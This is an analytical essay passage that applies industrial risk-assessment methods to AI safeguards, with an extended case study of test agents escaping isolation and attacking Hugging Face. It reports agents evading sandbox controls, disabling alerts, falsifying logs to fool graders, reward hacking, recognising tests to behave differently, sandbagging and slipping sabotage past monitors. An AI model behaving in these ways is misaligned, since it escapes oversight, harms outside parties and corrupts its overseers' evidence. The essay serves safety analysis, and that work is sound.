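Yang also found that improving one safeguard may add no protection when others are already in place. An extra set of rules reduced the miss rate of a rule-based safeguard from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting an action as missed unless the safeguard blocked it outright. But the extra rules caught none of the actions that had got past a group of three language models. A company that tested the rules alone would have seen an improvement, but not that it added no protection beyond the models on these actions.

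Safeguards that rely on the same human reviewer may not fail independently. One language model often asked for a human to review an action instead of blocking it. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if those requests counted as catches, and 9.8% if they did not. If several safeguards pass their doubtful cases to one reviewer, giving each safeguard full credit in a worksheet counts that reviewer several times, as with the vehicle's operator.

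### Seven ways to align a model

Some safeguards are methods of training or designing a model, which are harder to test side by side. Dung and Mai compared seven of them by reasoning about when each might fail:

- Human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers.
- AI feedback uses another model to rate the answers.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
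- In debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined work.

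The table shows whether each technique may fail under seven conditions:

| Technique | Safety costs too much | AI improves very far or suddenly | Models deceive early in training | AIs collude | Narrow training causes wide misbehaviour | Checking work is as hard as doing it | Good behaviour does not carry over to new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
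| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows. A developer who already uses human feedback would not cover any new conditions by adding either. Adding representation engineering would cover three more conditions, and adding debate as well would leave only the last column uncovered. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining debate with current training methods, though they know of no highly capable general model trained with debate.

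Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the table is a weak basis for a budget. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so it could stand for 2% or 90%. Two techniques that both get a "yes" might also fail on different occasions. The paper's text is inconsistent with its table in places. For example, they accept that the AIs in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, but the table gives "no" for both. They also leave out monitoring and other controls around a finished model, which include most of the measures the coding-agent company is considering.

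Their broader and more useful recommendation is that research should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable by itself.

### Many layers or one strong one

Using several safeguards in case one fails is called defence in depth. Engineers often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) asks whether defence in depth is always a good idea.

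OscarD accepts several reasons for using many layers of safeguards. Each extra pound spent on one layer usually buys less than the last, different threats may need different defences, and even a strong safeguard may have an undiscovered flaw. But layers that share a weakness add little, and an intelligent attacker can look for the weak point in each. For instance, no number of ordinary antivirus programs would stop a government's best hackers, so one highly secure layer might be better. More layers also make the system harder to understand. To show that a superintelligent AI is safe, OscarD would prefer one strong, checkable argument over several vaguer ones.

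Chin, commenting as zeshen, replied that he had never heard safety engineers present defence in depth as a choice between many leaky layers and one good one. They use the Swiss cheese model to show that even a very good barrier can fail, so a plant should have more than one. The model does not justify weakening each barrier. OscarD answered that money is limited, so somebody has to choose between strengthening a few layers and adding more.

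They are answering different questions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the same money buys either one barrier with a PFD of 0.01 or two barriers with PFDs of 0.1:

| Purchase | Chance that all barriers fail |
|---|---|
| One strong barrier | 0.01 |
| Two weaker barriers, independent | 0.01 |
| Two weaker barriers, where the second fails half the time when the first has failed | 0.05 |

OscarD is right that the single strong barrier is better when the budget is fixed and the barriers' weaknesses overlap. But if the company has already bought the strong barrier and can afford another, Chin's advice applies. A second barrier that fails half the time when the first has failed would still reduce the chance of failure from 0.01 to 0.005. The advice doesn't apply to a barrier that itself causes harm, like the automatic system that trapped the gas at Moerdijk.

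The case for a single strong layer also assumes that a company can build one. Dung and Mai doubt that any one technique could be reliable enough against catastrophic harm from current AI models. Yang notes that attackers who adapt their methods have defeated published defences against manipulation of language models. If a company cannot build a strong layer, its best remaining option is to combine imperfect safeguards that have as little in common as possible.

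### Making safeguards less alike

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* lists several differences that can make two barriers less likely to fail together. Applied to a petrol tank and a coding agent, they might look like this:

| What should differ | Petrol tank | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the safeguard observes | Liquid level; vapour outside the tank | Text of the agent's commands; network traffic |
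| Technology | Float switch; radar gauge | Language model; fixed rules |
| Path of the signal | Separate cables | Separate logs that the agent cannot edit |
| How it stops the accident | Closes a valve; stops a pump | Blocks the command; cuts the connection |
| Power supply | Mains; battery | Separate computers and accounts |

By this standard, the network allow-list differs more from the coding agent than a monitoring model does. It checks an address against a list, so a persuasive explanation from the agent cannot change the result. Buying the monitor from another company adds much less independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls company names weak evidence of independence, because AI companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models and use similar tests. Safeguards also need to depend on different people, so the vehicle's stop button would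 deserve more credit if someone on the factory floor could press it without waiting for the remote operator.

A company should also choose a new safeguard for its ability to catch what the others miss. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that, because models' errors overlap, a varied group of less accurate models can do better than a group of the most accurate ones. If the errors were independent, the most accurate models would form the best group.

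### Measuring the overlap

To measure a conditional PFD, testers run every safeguard on the same cases, including those an earlier safeguard has already stopped. They then count how often the new safeguard fails on the cases the others missed. Suppose the coding agent's automated tests miss 100 of 200 planted pieces of sabotaged code, as assumed in the worksheet. If the monitor catches about 50 of those 100, the original estimate was reasonable. If it catches about 10, the company should not buy the monitor first. A hundred cases are enough to tell these two results apart.

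Confirming a lower failure rate takes far more tests. To show with 95% confidence that the vehicle's LiDAR system fails less than 1% of the time when the detector has failed, testers would need about 300 detector failures with no LiDAR failure among them. If the detector fails one time in ten, they would have to stage about 3,000 navigation errors to get those 300 failures. Yang's 560 actions were too few to establish that even the rules and the language models were independent. Any link between them was too weak to detect in a sample of that size.

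Testing cannot show whether safeguards against the rarest accidents fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence between separately written programs at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Showing that two safeguards fail together less than once in a million demands would take about three million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli do not think engineers' arguments for independence are strong enough to replace those tests.

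A company can still work out how much overlap would change its decision. With the other estimates unchanged, the vehicle meets its target as long as the LiDAR system fails no more than one time in ten when the detector has failed. Showing that would take about 300 staged errors instead of 3,000. If the company leaves the stop button out of the calculation, the limit falls back to one in 100.

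## Does a model behave like a physical hazard?

A LiDAR system misses obstacles at the same rate whether or not anyone is testing it, so 300 staged errors are good evidence of how it will perform on the factory floor. A language model may recognise a test and behave differently. This is one of several ways in which a model can break the assumptions that plant engineers make about hazards:

| Assumption | Pressure vessel | Language model or agent | Unreliable worksheet column |
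|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates are stable | Steel corrodes slowly, and inspectors can measure how fast | The rate varies with the version, the task and the instructions | Initiating frequency |
| A tested safeguard keeps working the same way | A relief valve opens at the same pressure until it wears or sticks | A monitor tested on one model may miss more from the next | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) |
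| Every part has a specified purpose | The drawings give limits for pressure and temperature | Training rewards results, and nobody lists every acceptable way to get them | Deviation and cause |
| Physics limits the worst outcome | The blast cannot exceed the stored energy | The limit depends on what the agent can reach | Severity |
| The hazard does not respond to the safeguard | The gas behaves the same after an engineer adds a valve | Misusers, and some models, look for a way round | Frequency, PFD and residual risk |

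### Changing rates and ageing tests

If a vessel's wall has lost a millimetre of steel in ten years, an engineer can expect it to lose about another millimetre in the next ten, as long as the contents and temperature stay the same. An agent's behaviour can change far more from one task to the next. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of them had been communicating on an improvised message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before.

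A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the software around it and its version. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that customers get with Codex, its coding agent, cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model with a very hard or impossible task would exceed its authority. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, did so 48% of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time.

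A team could put some of this into a worksheet. HSE's longer version of LOPA has factors for enabling conditions, and "the agent has an impossible task" could be one. But the team would have to know beforehand that the condition mattered, and OpenAI measured its effect while investigating the attack.

The PFD column has a similar problem, because a safeguard's PFD can change when the model does. A relief valve that passes this month's test will probably work next month, because the steam has not changed. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour depends on what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. A PFD measured on Sol would therefore probably be too low for Astra, even if the monitor had not changed.

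New abilities can also produce failures that no existing test covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used for long, difficult tasks. It failed in ways that the company's tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and restored limited access. A plant would do much the same after a near miss, but AI developers replace their models several times a year, while the hazards of steam stay the same.

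### Unclear purposes and missing limits

A HAZOP looks for deviations from what the designers intended, so someone must first state that intent. Instructions to an agent leave a lot unstated. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) recounts a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. A team that looked only for agents disobeying their users would have missed this case.

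Training can make the intention even less clear. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had not wanted this, but it notes that it sometimes does want shortcuts, so the boundary is hard to draw. If a company can't say which shortcuts are deviations, different people will fill in the deviation column differently.

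Engineers can usually calculate the most harm a pressure vessel can do. For example, a vessel holding 10 cubic metres of air at ten times atmospheric pressure stores about as much energy as 5 kilograms of TNT, and no failure can release more than that. Chin worried that nobody can put such a limit on the harm from a powerful model. Adding up the harm each agent could do alone may not give a limit either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes how agents in the Hugging Face attack reached goals together that they could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

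A company can limit the harm an agent could do by disconnecting it from anything valuable. The severity rating is then only as reliable as the disconnection, which the agent may try to bypass.

### People who choose the weakest route

People who want to misuse a model change their methods when a company adds a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they make 100 attempts a year by three routes. The company strengthens the safeguard against disguised requests, cutting its PFD from 0.1 to 0.01. The other two safeguards each keep a PFD of 0.05.

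| Route | Attempts | Successes before | Successes after, if nobody changes route | Successes after, if people switch to stolen accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests | 60 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stolen accounts | 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 8 | 2.6 | 5 |

An ordinary worksheet would show the measure preventing 5.4 successes a year, but it prevents only 3 if the misusers switch routes. The PFDs are correct in both cases. The error comes from treating the number of attempts on each route as fixed.

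Attackers can also keep trying. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. If each attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker would now need about 330 attempts for an even chance of succeeding, compared with 18 at the earlier rate. An attacker who learned from each failure would need fewer. The PFD is about 0.002 for a single attempt but 0.5 for an attacker willing to make 330, so the worksheet has to specify the attacker. OpenAI does this in another test, which counts a defence as successful only if it stops every attempt the attacker is allowed.

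In his table for the factory vehicle, Chambers rated the occurrence of an attack on the sensors at 2 out of 10, using the same scale as for accidental faults. That may be right for a factory that nobody has a reason to attack. If somebody acquired a reason, the score could rise suddenly without any change to the vehicle.

### How training can hide failures

Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden failures, which they don't. A flat tyre is evident to the driver, but a flat spare may stay hidden until the driver needs it. Hidden failures make other problems worse. If the valve that should cut off a furnace's fuel has stuck open, nobody may notice until the furnace malfunctions and the fuel keeps flowing. The yearly test of the trip on the hypothetical petrol tank was meant to find such failures.

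Rogero, in his essay for MIRI, argues that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Testers sometimes use a honeypot, a simulated situation that gives a model a reason to deceive its trainers. If the model deceives them, a developer might train it to pass such tests. This would reward honesty, but it would also reward spotting the test or deceiving more skilfully. This problem does not arise with a float switch, which does not learn from being tested.

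OpenAI found some of what Rogero fears when it reviewed the training behind the Hugging Face attack. Cheating had increased over the training runs, and models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that an automated grader would not notice. But their written reasoning was explicit about this, so anyone who read it could have seen the failure, and OpenAI saw little evidence that the models tried to fool human reviewers.

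The two investigations differ on how well the tampering worked. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. Both may be right, because METR studied the July attack and OpenAI was describing its wider review. Even so, anyone filling in a worksheet should not treat an agent's transcript as an independent record of what the agent did.

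In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra may misbehave less, or the monitors may detect less of its misbehaviour. Astra stays within its authority more often in tests, and its written reasoning reveals less. OpenAI calls Astra better aligned, but it also wants methods of checking that do not rely on written reasoning.

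*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general difficulty with testing models. A model may behave differently in tests because it has learned their quirks or because doing so serves some other goal, and its behaviour within the tests looks the same in both cases.

### Models that recognise tests

By 2025, models had begun to mention tests in their reasoning. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from voicing suspicions of being tested 20% of the time to 80% during training.

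Li and colleagues also measured how well models can recognise tests when someone asks them to. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from recognising almost no tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

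Developers cannot avoid this just by keeping honeypots out of training. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training went on. Some clues that a scenario is a test are also hard to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that companies probably do not yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks that testers simulate, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test.

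Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. In a study that Infobae reports, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models on a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar cases from real use. The models' outputs expressed suspicion of a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 23% of the real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Performance depended on the purpose the model inferred. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, and in 23% when they took its aim to be resisting malicious instructions. The study covered only six models and matched the cases only roughly, but its result means that a company can't correct its test results by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

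A newer model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line stating that the task measured agents' behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative.

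Counting only the cases where a model says it suspects a test will miss some, because Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model does not always voice its awareness of a test. Researchers also disagree about how much the voiced reasoning matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing this reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little or no effect on their answers.

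Suppose an agent sabotages one job in 1,000 when it takes the work to be real and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of one in 5,000. If the next version recognises 98%, they will measure one in 50,000 and conclude that it is ten times safer, even though it sabotages real work just as often. Running more tests of the same kind would give them a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, but not of the rate in real work. They would learn more by checking samples of real work, provided they could recognise sabotage.

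### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident shows agents getting round safeguards in a real company. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, so it ran them without the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. It relied on isolation instead:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| A separate environment for each agent | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared service that supplied software |
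| No direct access to the internet | Agents reached the internet through the same service |
| Security alerts and on-call staff | Staff traced an alert on 27 June to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| Repairs after a break-in to the shared service | Agents found another way out within days |

About 700 agents joined the attack, which compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. The first two safeguards failed together because both depended on the shared service, much as the final alarm and the shutdown at Buncefield depended on one switch.

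OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce answers the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. They put much of their effort into getting round this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built.

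METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that any omission important to its conclusions is noted.

A worksheet could have listed the first part of this scenario, because OpenAI had already considered the danger of unauthorised connections and designed the isolation to prevent them. On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed. By 26 May others had succeeded, and at about that time an internal team saw both the messages and some forbidden internet access. From then on, its row in the worksheet could have included a known cause, a failed safeguard and a frequency based on real events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)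 describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The rest would have been much harder to foresee. Few teams would have written a row in which 700 agents, each with its own task, attack another company together to learn about an imaginary check. But the team could have found the right measure without predicting the motive. The row "Agent reaches the internet through the shared service and attacks an outside company" would have pointed to removing the service from that environment, which OpenAI did after the attack. OpenAI's incident response leaders had not grasped the importance of the agents' messages, which is the kind of feedback gap that STPA is meant to find.

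Even with the right row, a worksheet would have misled the team, because it would have counted OpenAI's repairs as reducing the risk. After agents broke into the shared service, OpenAI blocked the weak points it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to pass messages, and on the night of 9 July one got past the network controls. Liquid in a plant does not search for another way out when a leak is repaired, but these agents kept looking for new routes after the repairs. They came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier routes were open.

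OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for.

### Counting safeguards against an adversary

Risk analysts dealt with hazards that respond to defences long before AI agents existed. Terrorism analysts, for example, can model an attacker who studies the defences and then picks the best remaining target. The defender looks for the measures that make the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible.

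In the invented misuse example, suppose that all 100 attempts go to whichever route is weakest. Strengthening the safeguard against disguised requests cuts the successes from 10 to 5, because the two next-weakest routes each have a PFD of 0.05. Strengthening only one of those two would then achieve nothing, since every attempt would use the other, but strengthening both would help. If the company scored these two measures separately, each would have a value of zero and it would buy neither, so it has to score combinations of measures.

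Security reviews of plant hazard studies can use a blunter rule. For each row of the study, reviewers ask whether an attacker could cause the first failure, and they give no credit to any safeguard the attacker could also defeat. They would still count a spring-loaded relief valve as protection against a hacker, but not a shutdown controlled by a computer on the hacked network.

The rule could greatly change the estimate for an isolated AI agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents try to escape 10 times a year, and that the container and the network block each have a PFD of 0.01. LOPA gives an estimate of 0.001 escapes a year. If the agents can attack both safeguards, neither counts in the security review, so its estimate is 10 escapes a year. The company would then look for a measure that the agents can't attack, such as having no network connection.

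Researchers and developers have applied parts of this reasoning to AI. Murray and colleagues assumed in their cybercrime models that AI companies' safeguards would not reduce the risk. Since the attack, OpenAI has been redesigning its research systems on the assumption that an agent may compromise any single service or computer, and it is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses. It has also instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and reports that the model could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. Tests like these help a security reviewer estimate a safeguard's PFD against a model that is trying to evade it, but they do not show how often the model would try without instructions.

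Giving no credit to a barrier that an agent could eventually defeat can be too strict. If the agent needs two days to get through and staff can stop it within an hour of an alert, the barrier is valuable. The terrorism models have a different weakness. They require the analyst to know what the attacker wants and believes. An analyst who assumed that the July agents understood the real scoring rules would have expected them to submit their answers and stop.

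### Failures that fit the physical analogy

The analogy with physical hazards works best when nothing in the system gains from getting round the safeguard. Adding LiDAR to a factory vehicle, for example, does not make the floor more reflective. The vehicle's trouble with glare, dark objects and a changing layout therefore suits a HAZOP or a LOPA, as long as the team updates the rates and checks for shared weaknesses. Many ordinary errors by language models, such as misreading a date or inventing a reference, are similar. They happen often enough for a company to measure their rate on the version it uses.

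Training can still make ordinary errors harder to see if it rewards work that merely looks successful. In peralice's experiments, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sometimes gave different numbers from those in its code. A company should therefore count errors by checking the work, not the agent's account of it.

Accidental deletion of a customer's files by the coding agent is a good candidate for a worksheet. The company can find out from its own records how often this happens. It can also keep backups that the agent cannot reach, which will restore the files whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested.
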